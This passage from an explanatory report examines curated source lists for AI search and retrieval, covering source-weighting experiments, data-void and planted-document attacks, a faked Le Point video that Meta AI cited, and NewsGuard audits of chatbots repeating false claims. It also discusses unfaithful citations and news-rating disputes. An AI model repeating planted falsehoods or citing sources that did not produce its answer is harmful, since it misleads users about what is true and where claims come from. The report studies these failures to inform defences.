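The backup also weakens the collection's protection against manipulation. Questions go to the web when the collection's experts haven't written about the subject, and some of these subjects are data voids. An attacker can plant a false claim without getting into the collection by choosing a subject it leaves out. A developer could reduce the risk by borrowing Hilltop's rule and requiring two unrelated sources for any answer from the web. The answer should also show whether it came from the vetted collection or the web, because readers may otherwise assume that an editor approved both.

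### Weighting sources instead of excluding them

A reliability prior is less absolute than a filter. The ranking program multiplies each page's similarity to the question by a weight for the kind of source it comes from:

score = similarity × weight

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this formula on health documents. They set the weights by hand:

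| Kind of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Report from an organisation | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| Written by users | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose someone asks whether a certain tablet is safe to crush. A government leaflet that mentions the subject briefly has a similarity of 0.70, while a pharmacist's page that answers the question directly has a similarity of 0.90. The leaflet's source has a weight of 0.90, but nobody has classified the pharmacist's site, so its weight is 0.35. Multiplying similarity by weight gives the leaflet a score of 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 and the pharmacist's page a score of 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.315.

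No improvement to her page could close that gap, because even a perfect similarity of 1 would give it a score of only 0.35. Any peer-reviewed article with a similarity above 0.37 would beat that. With these weights, an unknown source can rank first only when the better-known ones have almost nothing on the subject. Her page would also score higher if someone classified her site as a blog, which seems a poor reason to raise its rank. If the weight for unknown sources were 0.75, her page would score 0.675 and rank above the leaflet.

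The test used 120 documents and ten questions on subjects such as vaccine safety and antibiotic resistance. For each question, the program took the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and kept the top five. Precision, the share of the top five that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 24 to 36 of the 50 documents kept across all ten questions.

The weight depends only on the kind of source, so it is a little odd that it found more pages on the right topic. The relevant documents in this collection may have come mostly from the highly weighted kinds of source. If so, the gain could be smaller in other collections. Ten questions are also too few for a firm conclusion, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon ran no significance test. They measured which documents the program retrieved, not whether a model's answers improved.

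The weights did little to keep false information out of the top results. The researchers had planted ten misleading documents, written to resemble the questions and correctly labelled as AI-generated or written by users. These documents filled 32% of the top-five places without the weights (16 places) and 28% with them (14 places). The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

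Multiplying similarity by source weight may explain why so many survived. A false post with a similarity of 0.80 and a weight of 0.40 scores 0.32. A journal article on another subject, with a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 0.95, scores 0.285 and ranks lower. Weights can only change the ranking of pages that exist, so they don't help much where reliable ones are missing. The source labels in this test were also accurate. When the researchers gave planted documents the labels of more reliable sources, the weights had even less effect on them.

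A narrower range of weights would be fairer to the pharmacist, but it may also improve precision less. On four of the questions, the weights in the table raised precision from 0.50 to 0.80. A set whose highest and lowest weights differed by only 0.25 raised it to 0.55, or one more relevant document out of 20. If larger tests showed the same, developers would have to choose between higher precision and a fair chance for unknown sources.

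Trust scores could make this choice less stark. Gyöngyi and colleagues suggested using TrustRank to adjust search results as well as to look for spam. A program could weight each unclassified site by its trust score instead of giving them all a flat 0.35. If a university hospital linked to the pharmacist's page, her weight would rise without anyone reviewing her site, but a spammer's site would gain just as much if it got a link from the hospital.

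Developers can already use a simple kind of prior. The search company Brave lets them write sets of rules, called Goggles, that promote, demote or remove chosen sites, including in the results it supplies to language models. A rule that only promotes approved sites would not change the score of the pharmacist's page, but the promoted pages could still push it out of the few that a model reads.

### Asking the model to choose, and checking what it cites

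The easiest way to use a list is to put it in the prompt. In one of its sample prompts, OpenAI asks the model to prioritise reliable, up-to-date sources, such as peer-reviewed research, health organisations and regulators. Pages from other sources, such as the pharmacist's, stay in the results, and the model can still use them.

A developer can use an instruction to express preferences that a list of domains can't, such as for the original document instead of a news report about it, or for the latest version of a guideline. But nothing enforces the instruction, and in the Icelandic prompt test most citations still went to sites that were not on the list. The model also chooses from what the search engine returns, so an instruction can't help a good page that is missing from the results unless it leads the model to search differently.

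The most demanding option is to have a person or another program read each page, either before the model uses it or after the model has cited it, and reject pages that are unreliable or don't support the answer. Of these methods, only this one judges the pharmacist's page by its content. It could also catch an outdated article on an approved site, like the one about PayPal's chief executive.

It is hard to judge a page's reliability from the page alone. Cultural institutions such as museums need accurate facts and can't simply trust what a search finds. *Towards a Curatorial Agent for Heritage Institutions* (Pshenova and Ahn, 2025) describes a program that vets web pages before a language model uses them. The program could filter the pages for a given search term, but its classifications were only moderately good. A fluent page with invented facts can look much like an accurate one, and a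 program with nothing to compare it with may be unable to tell the difference. People can investigate further, but at the Icelandic reviewers' rate of about €10 an answer, no service with millions of users could afford to have them check everything.

### Adding sources to the list

Each method fails in a different way, so a developer can use several together. A blocklist can remove known propaganda sites before the search, a prior can favour established sources among the remaining pages, and a check can then cover only the few pages the model cites. This order also saves work, because the check takes the most work per page and covers the fewest pages.

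The check could also help the list grow. Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed using TrustRank to screen sites and suggest which ones an expert should examine more closely. They also suggested choosing seeds in stages, using the expert's verdicts from each round to pick the next sites to review. An AI service could do something similar with its own records. If the model kept citing the pharmacist's page and the page kept passing the check, the service could send it to an editor. Once the editor approved it, the system could use it under the strictest domain filter. The editor would have to review only the unlisted pages that users' questions had already brought up.

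## Does a better source list make the system more honest?

The usual argument for curation is that a model that reads good pages will write true answers. The neurology experiment supports this for questions the list covers. But an honest system also has to report fairly what its sources contain, cite the ones it used, and admit when the answer isn't in them. The system does all of this after retrieving the pages, so a source list can influence it only indirectly.

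### When sources disagree

With a curated list, a model retrieves fewer conflicting claims, but two approved sources can still give different dates or figures. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which source models follow when two disagree. They used 13 publicly downloadable models from four families released in 2024 and 2025. To keep the models from relying on memory, they tested them on 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, using 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality.

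Each model had to choose between the two versions, first without sources and then with an invented source on each table. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the choice:

preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model assigns to version A. Suppose a model gives A 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media account. Its preference for the registry is then 15 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders so that any bias toward the first table would cancel out.

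Overall, the models favoured governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. They preferred any named source, even an unknown social media account, to a table marked as having no source. So models already favour the kinds of source an editor would probably approve. But the agencies and newspapers in the test were fictional, so the models were responding to official-sounding names, and anyone can give a website such a name.

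Repeating a table reversed the ranking of sources. When two social media accounts each supplied a copy of the same table and a government agency supplied the rival version, every model favoured the social media version, with an average shift of 34 points. The shift was almost as large (30 points) when one account supplied both copies, even though this added no new source. When the researchers listed both accounts above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government version. The shift depended mostly on how often the text appeared, and hardly at all on how many sources backed it.

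An allowlist can keep out the Pravda network, but it wouldn't stop approved newspapers from all printing the same agency report, so the model could see one mistake repeated in five trusted sources. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by almost 80% and kept most of the original preferences.

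The models also rarely flagged a dispute as unresolvable. A further test let them choose "Can't be answered", which was clearly the right choice when neither table had a source. The three OLMo-2 models gave it a probability of about 1% or less. Qwen2.5 32B did best, at 59%, but fell to 46% once the tables had sources. An honest answer would mention the disagreement, even where it may be reasonable to choose a government registry over an anonymous account.

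The test didn't allow that kind of answer, because the models had to pick an option without reasoning first. A chatbot that writes in sentences can do better. One question in NPR's July 2026 experiment asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT found weak sources and described them honestly, replying that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

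### False claims under a trusted name

Favouring reputable sources is a disadvantage when one of them is wrong. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose facts that a model had stated correctly in all 30 attempts, then put a misleading text before the question. Some texts took true facts about the right answer and falsely attributed them to a wrong one. Others were true but irrelevant, such as facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer was Newton.

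One such text, attributed to a particular source, lowered accuracy from about 100% to between 75% and 88%, depending on the model and its knowledge of related facts. On the Qwen3 model, texts attributed to blogs, academic papers or famous news outlets lowered accuracy more than texts attributed to friends. The models still answered mostly correctly, but falsehoods with a better source label misled them more often, even on facts they otherwise always got right.

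Step-by-step reasoning wasn't a reliable defence. It raised the loss of accuracy from 24% to 40% among the facts Qwen3 had learned least securely. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer reduced the loss to 15%. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, gave NPR similar advice from his own experience, suggesting that people ask a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again.

Someone can also impersonate a trusted source. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it. An allowlist would have made the system more honest as well as more accurate here, because a domain filter selects pages by their address, regardless of the names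 printed on them. With *Le Point*'s real domain on the list and the pro-Russian sites off it, the search would have found no such report to cite. The allowlist would have failed if an approved site had presented the video as genuine.

A related tactic is to make a partisan site look like a local news outlet. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a September 2026 NewsGuard audit of how seven chatbots handled US election questions. Of 168 answers, 48% cited at least one of a group of such sites, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The Alaska Navigator, for example, sounds like a regional paper, but One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind it.

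NewsGuard built its prompts around twelve of these sites, so the 48% isn't an estimate for ordinary election questions. The company also sells source labels, which gives it an interest in the result. Still, almost never mentioning ownership is a failure to report sources fairly, whatever the true citation rate. A plain allowlist wouldn't correct this, because it only admits or excludes sites. It would help more if the editors also recorded who owns each site and the system passed that information to the model.

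### Did the cited document cause the answer?

A system can find a reliable page, describe it fairly and still misstate where its answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss traced part of the cause by swapping internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document named Kampala.

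One influential signal was at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but the signal differed because in one run the name had already appeared in the document. Swapping the signal at that word alone was enough to restore or break the citation. The signal at the answer, "Kampala", had less influence than the researchers expected. One would expect that signal to matter if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

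The researchers could also adjust citing directly. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. Weakening a more strictly selected set of these components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On harder questions that required several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

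van Dort and Heuss concluded that a citation may come from a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. They didn't trace how the answer itself formed, so they haven't shown that the model ignored the document, and one small model may not represent larger ones. If the finding does generalise, a curated corpus could even make unfaithful citations harder to notice. A collection of migraine guidelines will share names with almost any question about migraine, so a model answering from memory will always have a respectable page to cite.

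Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan compared a Qwen model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. Every model received the same five passages, so differences in how they search couldn't affect the result. The table shows how often a citation moved to a passage with four planted words, as in the Heath Ledger example.

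| Questions from | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The test would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. R-Search did slightly worse than the original on all four sets. Some citations moved to a passage about a different question when that passage contained the four words. The original model cited such a passage in 2% to 11% of cases, while the models almost never cited one without the words (17 times in 7,625).

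The altered passage offers little support, if any, because "Heath Ledger plays the" isn't a statement, and the article that answered the question was still there. Khan and Bhuyan propose measuring and rewarding faithful citations directly. That would change the model's training, which the owner of a source list usually doesn't control.

### Admitting gaps

NewsGuard's monthly audits show how the rate of non-answers changed as chatbots gained web search. NewsGuard gave major chatbots false claims from the news, in neutral, leading and malicious prompts, and recorded whether they repeated the claim, debunked it or gave no answer. The last column below excludes non-answers.

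| Audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it | Repeated, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) describes a trade-off in which chatbots stopped declining questions once they could search, but then treated unreliable pages as credible. Between August 2024 and August 2025, non-answers fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and debunks by 14. If one false answer does as much harm as one debunk does good, answering every question did slightly more harm than good.

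The scoring rule used for the Icelandic service makes this precise. A debunk earns 1, a non-answer 0, and a false answer costs w:

August 2024: 0.51 − 0.18w

August 2025: 0.65 − 0.35w

The two are equal at w ≈ 0.82. With any higher penalty for a false answer, the cautious chatbots of 2024 score better. NewsGuard (2025) also reports a broader failure rate that counts non-answers as failures, and this rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved therefore depends on whether admitting ignorance counts as a failure.

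The "doubling" looks less reliable when the comparison includes results from summer 2025. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the chatbots answered almost everything but repeated only 20% of the false claims, barely more than a year earlier. The rate was 15 points higher a month later, so a comparison ending in July would have shown little change. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, which makes the test harder when events move fast. In June, according to NewsGuard (2025), reliable reporting often appeared after the false claims did. The disappearance of non-answers is better supported, since their share fell in each successive audit in the table.

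It is unclear whether chatbots have since started to decline to answer more often. NewsGuard's public summary for January 2026 gives no figure for non-answers. In the latest edition, from May 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten claims, but its public summary gives no rates. Some products were still doing badly that spring. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* reports an April 2026 NewsGuard test in which Le Chat repeated half of the state-sponsored falsehoods in English and 57% in French.

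None of these audits tested a curated list, but experiments with inadequate documents suggest why models decline to answer less often when they use search. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers about 10% of the time with no documents and 66% of the time with documents that didn't contain enough information. The model usually declined to answer without documents, but when given a page on the right subject, it tended to answer whether or not the page contained the answer.

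A closed collection may help because its gaps are easier to see. The open web has a page that resembles almost any question, but an archive from 2012 has nothing about a vote in 2026, so the passages a search returns will often be plainly irrelevant. The owner of a closed collection also usually instructs the model to answer only from the documents, which allows it to decline when they don't contain the answer. Most of the Icelandic archive's failed answers were refusals of this kind. But a similarity search returns its closest matches however poor they are, and a passage that resembles the question without answering it can cause the same error as a page from the open web, as happened with Lexis+ AI's answer about the invented judge.

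A model's training matters as much as the source collection. Khan and Bhuyan gave all their models the same passages and the same instruction to reply "I don't know" when the passages fell short. The models had all started from the same weights, but they gave that reply to between 15% and 52% of questions, depending on the model. A service that replaced its model but kept its sources and prompt could therefore see it decline to answer three times as often, or a third as often.

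A system can also mislead when it admits to finding nothing. If it has searched only 670 articles, "the approved sources don't cover this" is honest, but "there is no evidence for this" may not be. Caulfield gives the example of a conspiracy theory debunked only in Turkish. A system limited to English-language outlets could truthfully report that its sources had no debunking, but not that none existed.

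Filling the gap with a reliable page isn't always enough either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about false claims and fake content circulating online. It received misinformation both before and after it published articles about those claims and that content.

### Should a model defer to official sources?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, but neither set of rules is a source list. OpenAI's Model Spec, in a passage the company pointed out to NPR, tells the assistant to use evidence-based information from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support". The 2025 text also ranks a correct answer with caveats above no answer, and no answer above any wrong answer, with a confident wrong answer last. By that ranking, the chatbots that stopped declining to answer and began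 repeating falsehoods got worse.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. It also says Claude should be sceptical of unreliable websites. So Claude should give weight to a good source without treating its approval as proof.

One guideline named smoking as a risk factor for infection after a fracture, but on weak evidence. A system that simply deferred to the source list would state the risk as a fact. A calibrated system would cite the same page and report the recommendation, but it would also be honest about the uncertainty by adding that the evidence is weak. The companies' rules describe what they want their models to do, but don't establish what the models actually do.

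*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, argues for standards that apply across companies. It proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. It also suggests training on curated datasets and having institutions test systems before and after release. Curated sources fit this proposal well, because a system that ignores a readily available guideline and repeats a rumour is clearly negligent, while one that copies a rare misprint from a respected reference work probably isn't.

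Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. A source list could be captured in a similar way. If someone with an agenda removed the inconvenient outlets, the system could still quote accurately, cite what it used and decline questions outside its sources. It would pass every test of honesty in this section but give its users a false picture.

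One outdated official document can be enough for a source list to spread errors, as the experiments with expired guidance showed. A system restricted to approved sources may have no other page to reveal the mistake, and the lack of disagreement makes the answer look more certain than it is. A system that used only AAN sources would likewise give American advice without mentioning that European neurologists recommend something else.

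Attributing claims to their sources can reduce the harm. "The 2019 guideline recommends a monthly blood test" is true even if the recommendation is out of date, and it lets the reader see whose claim it is and how old. If the system instead says "You need a monthly blood test", it repeats the list's error as its own claim. Attribution adds a few words, and a developer can ask for it in the prompt whether the sources come from a list or from the open web.

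### Do readers trust reputable citations too much?

People have some reason to be wary of chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes. About half of the US adults in that group have seen information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third have had difficulty telling true claims from false ones. They could easily rely on a familiar source name under an answer.

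van Dort and Heuss cite research showing that explanations increase people's trust in an AI system's output even when the explanations are misleading. Citations may have a similar effect, especially in medicine or law, where most readers can't easily judge the source for themselves. This is an inference from work on explanations, and a citation differs in one important way, because the reader can open it and check.

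A neurology journal's name is good evidence that the journal's advice is sound, but much weaker evidence that an AI answer reports the advice correctly. In the 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews, unsupported claims were about as common with credible sources as with weaker ones. A reader who sees a respected journal cited and decides not to click may therefore miss an error in how the answer reports it.

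A good list could make that habit worse. Someone who checks ten links and finds ten sound publications will reasonably conclude that the sources are reliable, and may stop checking even though only checking would catch the remaining errors. On the open web, an odd-looking site at least gives readers some reason to be careful.

Warnings in an answer don't help much if they come too late. Meta AI mentioned only in its sixth paragraph, and again at the end, that it had found no official French or Ukrainian confirmation of the story it credited to *Le Point*. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that such caveats are better than none, but doubted that they excuse an answer that makes readers scroll through repeated disinformation first. A doubt about the only source belongs in the first sentence, next to the claim. The system could also show the exact passage it relied on beside each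 citation, so that readers could check the claim against it without opening the page.

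## Who decides what is on the list, and can it be neutral?

A hospital can approve a few guidelines for its own chatbot, but a general AI service would need judgements about tens of thousands of websites. It can buy them from a rating organisation, use ones made by volunteers, or get them from a crowd or a language model. NewsGuard, which sells ratings and also audits chatbots, claims that it covers more than 35,000 sources and that its users include leading AI companies and search engines.

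A list could be called neutral because the rater applies the same rule to every site, or because left-wing and right-wing sites do equally well on it. It can't be neutral in both ways if one side's sites break the rule more often. A useful list also has to favor accurate sites over inaccurate ones, so the argument is mostly about who judges accuracy and whether they judge it fairly.

### NewsGuard's nine criteria

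NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, gives the points for each criterion:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
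| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site gets all the points for a criterion or none of them, and NewsGuard calls any site that scores below 60 unreliable.

This arithmetic can have odd results. A site that often publishes serious falsehoods loses 22 points for them and 18 more for irresponsible reporting. If it passes every other test, it scores 60, or "Credible with Exceptions". A volunteer-run site that has never published a falsehood, but has issued no corrections, mixes news with opinion, and doesn't name its owner, editor or authors, scores 57.5, which NewsGuard considers unreliable. In practice, the first site would probably leave its falsehoods uncorrected too and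 fall to 47.5.

A NewsGuard analyst with training in journalism researches each site and drafts the rating. At least one senior editor and the company's two chief executives then review it. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment before publishing the rating, and it prints any reply. The publisher can also send a longer complaint, which NewsGuard posts on its website. The published process includes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

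NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical and argues that there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. The argument is good for corrections but weaker for the criterion worth the most points, because an analyst has to decide which falsehoods are important enough to count, and people with different politics may disagree about that.

### Other raters

Media Bias/Fact Check, which Dave Van Zandt founded, has a small team that rates sites separately for political bias and factual reporting. Factual reporting is scored on a 10-point scale, where higher scores are worse. A score of 7 or more means "low" or "very low", according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Publishers who disagree with a rating can write to Media Bias/Fact Check, which keeps a public log of corrections and changed ratings. Ad Fontes Media instead rates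 individual articles. At least three analysts read each one, with a balance of people who describe themselves as left, right and centre.

Wikipedia's editors keep a public table of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have discussed repeatedly. Any editor can ask on a noticeboard whether a source is reliable. Others respond with arguments and examples, and a volunteer sums up the consensus, which is supposed to depend on the strength of the arguments rather than the number of votes. The table's ratings range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means editors should normally avoid the source. Editors decided in 2017 that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable.

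A publisher has no special right of appeal at Wikipedia, but anyone can start a new discussion. The table can also rate an outlet differently by subject. Fox News, for example, has had a lower rating for politics and science than for its other reporting. The editors designed the table for writing an encyclopedia, and they warn against inferring anything about a source's quality from its absence. An AI developer who used the table as an allowlist would be ignoring that warning.

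A crowd rates outlets by averaging many people's trust, whereas a language model rates them by whatever standard the prompt sets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as an experienced independent journalist and rank two outlets by their journalistic standards. A publisher that objects to such a rating has nobody to appeal to, and the rating may change when the developer switches to a new model.

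### How closely do the ratings agree?

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 domains. They rescaled each set to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Here are some of the scores, including those from eight professional fact-checkers who had rated 60 sites for an earlier study:

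| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The dash is there because NewsGuard let the researchers publish only five of its scores. Common Dreams is a left-wing site, so the fact-checkers did not give low scores only to right-wing sites.

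The correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Lin and colleagues concluded that experts generally agree on which sites are better than others. But the lower end of that range is modest, and agreement about the order of sites doesn't settle which ones belong on a list. A list with a cut-off of 0.60 would include Fox News if it used Ad Fontes's scores but exclude it if it used NewsGuard's or Media Bias/Fact Check's, although all three gave it almost the same score.

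The comparisons also cover only sites that more than one organisation had rated. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check had both rated 1,691 sites, about 17% of the sites that either had rated. For the rest, a developer would have only one of the two ratings.

Ordinary people can come close to experts in judging news sources. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked almost 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the crowd's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with fact-checkers' ratings of the same sites. The task was fairly easy because the sites ranged from mainstream outlets to ones that published invented news. The crowd did much worse when the researchers counted only ratings from people who knew the site, because unfamiliarity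 was a useful warning sign. But unfamiliarity would also count against a good site that few people know.

Experts agree less when they judge single articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, the accuracy ratings of three professional fact-checkers had an average correlation of 0.62. All three put an article in the same category 49.3% of the time, and each chose a different category 8.7% of the time. Given this disagreement, a crowd can't be expected to match the experts perfectly.

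Language models have had mixed results in rating the credibility of news outlets. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites a test by Yang and Menczer in which ChatGPT's ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with those of human experts. Yang and Menczer later audited nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models agreed with one another (an average correlation of 0.79) more than with the experts (0.50), and all of them favoured liberal outlets in their default settings.

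GPT-4 seemed to do much better at labelling political bias. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) gave it only the sites' web addresses, and its labels had a correlation of 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. But the model declined to label about two-thirds of the sites, especially less popular ones. Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes its ratings online, so many of them may have been in GPT-4's training data. If so, part of the agreement comes from GPT-4 reproducing those ratings. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) examined how models make such judgements and found patterns linking their credibility ratings to particular words. A model could therefore favour a site because its wording resembles that of reliable sites.

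### Why agreement doesn't prove neutrality

Raters can agree because they are right or because they share a bias. Most professional raters are journalists or researchers, often with similar ideas about what good journalism looks like. If they all undervalued a campaigning newspaper that did careful investigations, their ratings of it would still agree. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the ratings would not remove a bias they all share. Yang and Menczer's audit found this pattern in nine models, which agreed closely with one another while leaning the same way.

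The six sets of ratings are not fully independent. One, the Iffy index, lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as having low credibility. Another combines lists from several media and fact-checking organisations. Some of the agreement may therefore come from raters using the same original judgements.

Unequal scores for left and right don't prove bias, because a fair rater and a biased one can produce the same totals. Suppose a country has 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing news sites, and a rater rejects 10 on the left and 30 on the right. A fair rater would get this result if 10 of the left-wing sites and 30 of the right-wing ones regularly published falsehoods. A biased rater would get the same result if only 10 sites on each side did so and the rater wrongly rejected another 20 on the right.

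A study of NewsGuard's ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries supports the first explanation. US sources scored lower than those elsewhere, and right-leaning US sources scored especially low. Lead author Jula Lühring argues in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025) that an inherent bias is unlikely because many small partisan sites in the US lack editorial standards and transparency. The researchers also checked by hand for sites NewsGuard had left out in the US, Britain and Germany. They found almost none with substantial traffic, and the gaps didn't favour either side.

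The check of missing sites is good evidence that NewsGuard doesn't choose sites by their politics. The explanation for the low scores is less independent, because it relies on NewsGuard's own criteria. Someone who thinks those criteria favour established newspapers would expect the same result.

Better evidence comes from raters whom conservatives have less reason to distrust. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Pro-Trump users shared far more links to low-quality news sites than pro-Biden users did, even when the researchers defined "low quality" using only the ratings of ordinary Republicans. The study did not test how fairly NewsGuard rates each site, but its results make it hard to attribute the whole difference in sharing to liberal raters.

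### The political dispute

Critics on the right argue that NewsGuard favours traditional newspapers and penalises conservative outlets, according to InfluenceWatch. Their strongest argument holds even if every score is right. Advertisers place most of their ads through agencies, so if the large agencies all use the same list, one company's opinion can cut off much of a publisher's income. Brendan Carr, who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of belonging to a "censorship cartel". AI search could concentrate power in a similar way if a few large companies relied on the same ratings.

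NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) answers that the ratings are journalism, that customers decide what to do with them, and that no government body should decide what news people read. It also points out that NewsGuard rates Fox News above MSNBC and the conservative *Daily Caller* above the liberal *Daily Kos*. These examples rebut the claim that NewsGuard always favours the left, but NewsGuard picked them, so they can't show that its ratings are fair overall. NewsGuard also has critics on the left, including the site Consortium News, which sued it for defamation. A federal court dismissed the case.

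Wikipedia's table has faced similar complaints. In October 2025, US Senator Ted Cruz objected that it gave the liberal Southern Poverty Law Center a top rating while the conservative Heritage Foundation was blacklisted. Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, wants it to abolish source blacklists. Editors defend the table as a record of public arguments that anyone can read and reopen. They blocked links to Heritage in early 2025 after news reports that it planned to identify some Wikipedia editors, so the block also concerned their safety. But openness doesn't guarantee balance, because the people who decide are those with the time and patience for long discussions.

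### What the US government has done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, took up the complaint about advertising. On 20 May 2025, it sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts and covered the company's ratings, methods and customers. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages but called the demand retaliation for its journalism. In January 2026, the company asked the FTC to withdraw the demand.

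In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson denied NewsGuard's petition. He wrote that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to withhold ads. He noted that NewsGuard's was one of seventeen such demands still outstanding, and argued that this refuted its claim of retaliation. NewsGuard had based that claim largely on Ferguson's own earlier statements. In November 2024, he had accused it of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media.

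A judge had found a similar argument persuasive in another case. In August 2025, the court blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation (Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). The FTC appealed.

The FTC also placed limits on NewsGuard's potential customers. When the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merged, the FTC's draft order of June 2025 barred them from using lists based on political or ideological viewpoints. The final version, the FTC's *Decision and Order* of September 2025, also covers lists based on journalistic standards set by a third party. NewsGuard attributes the change to a complaint from Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard rating. Under the order, an individual advertiser can still ask for such a list, but Omnicom can't offer it to another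 client.

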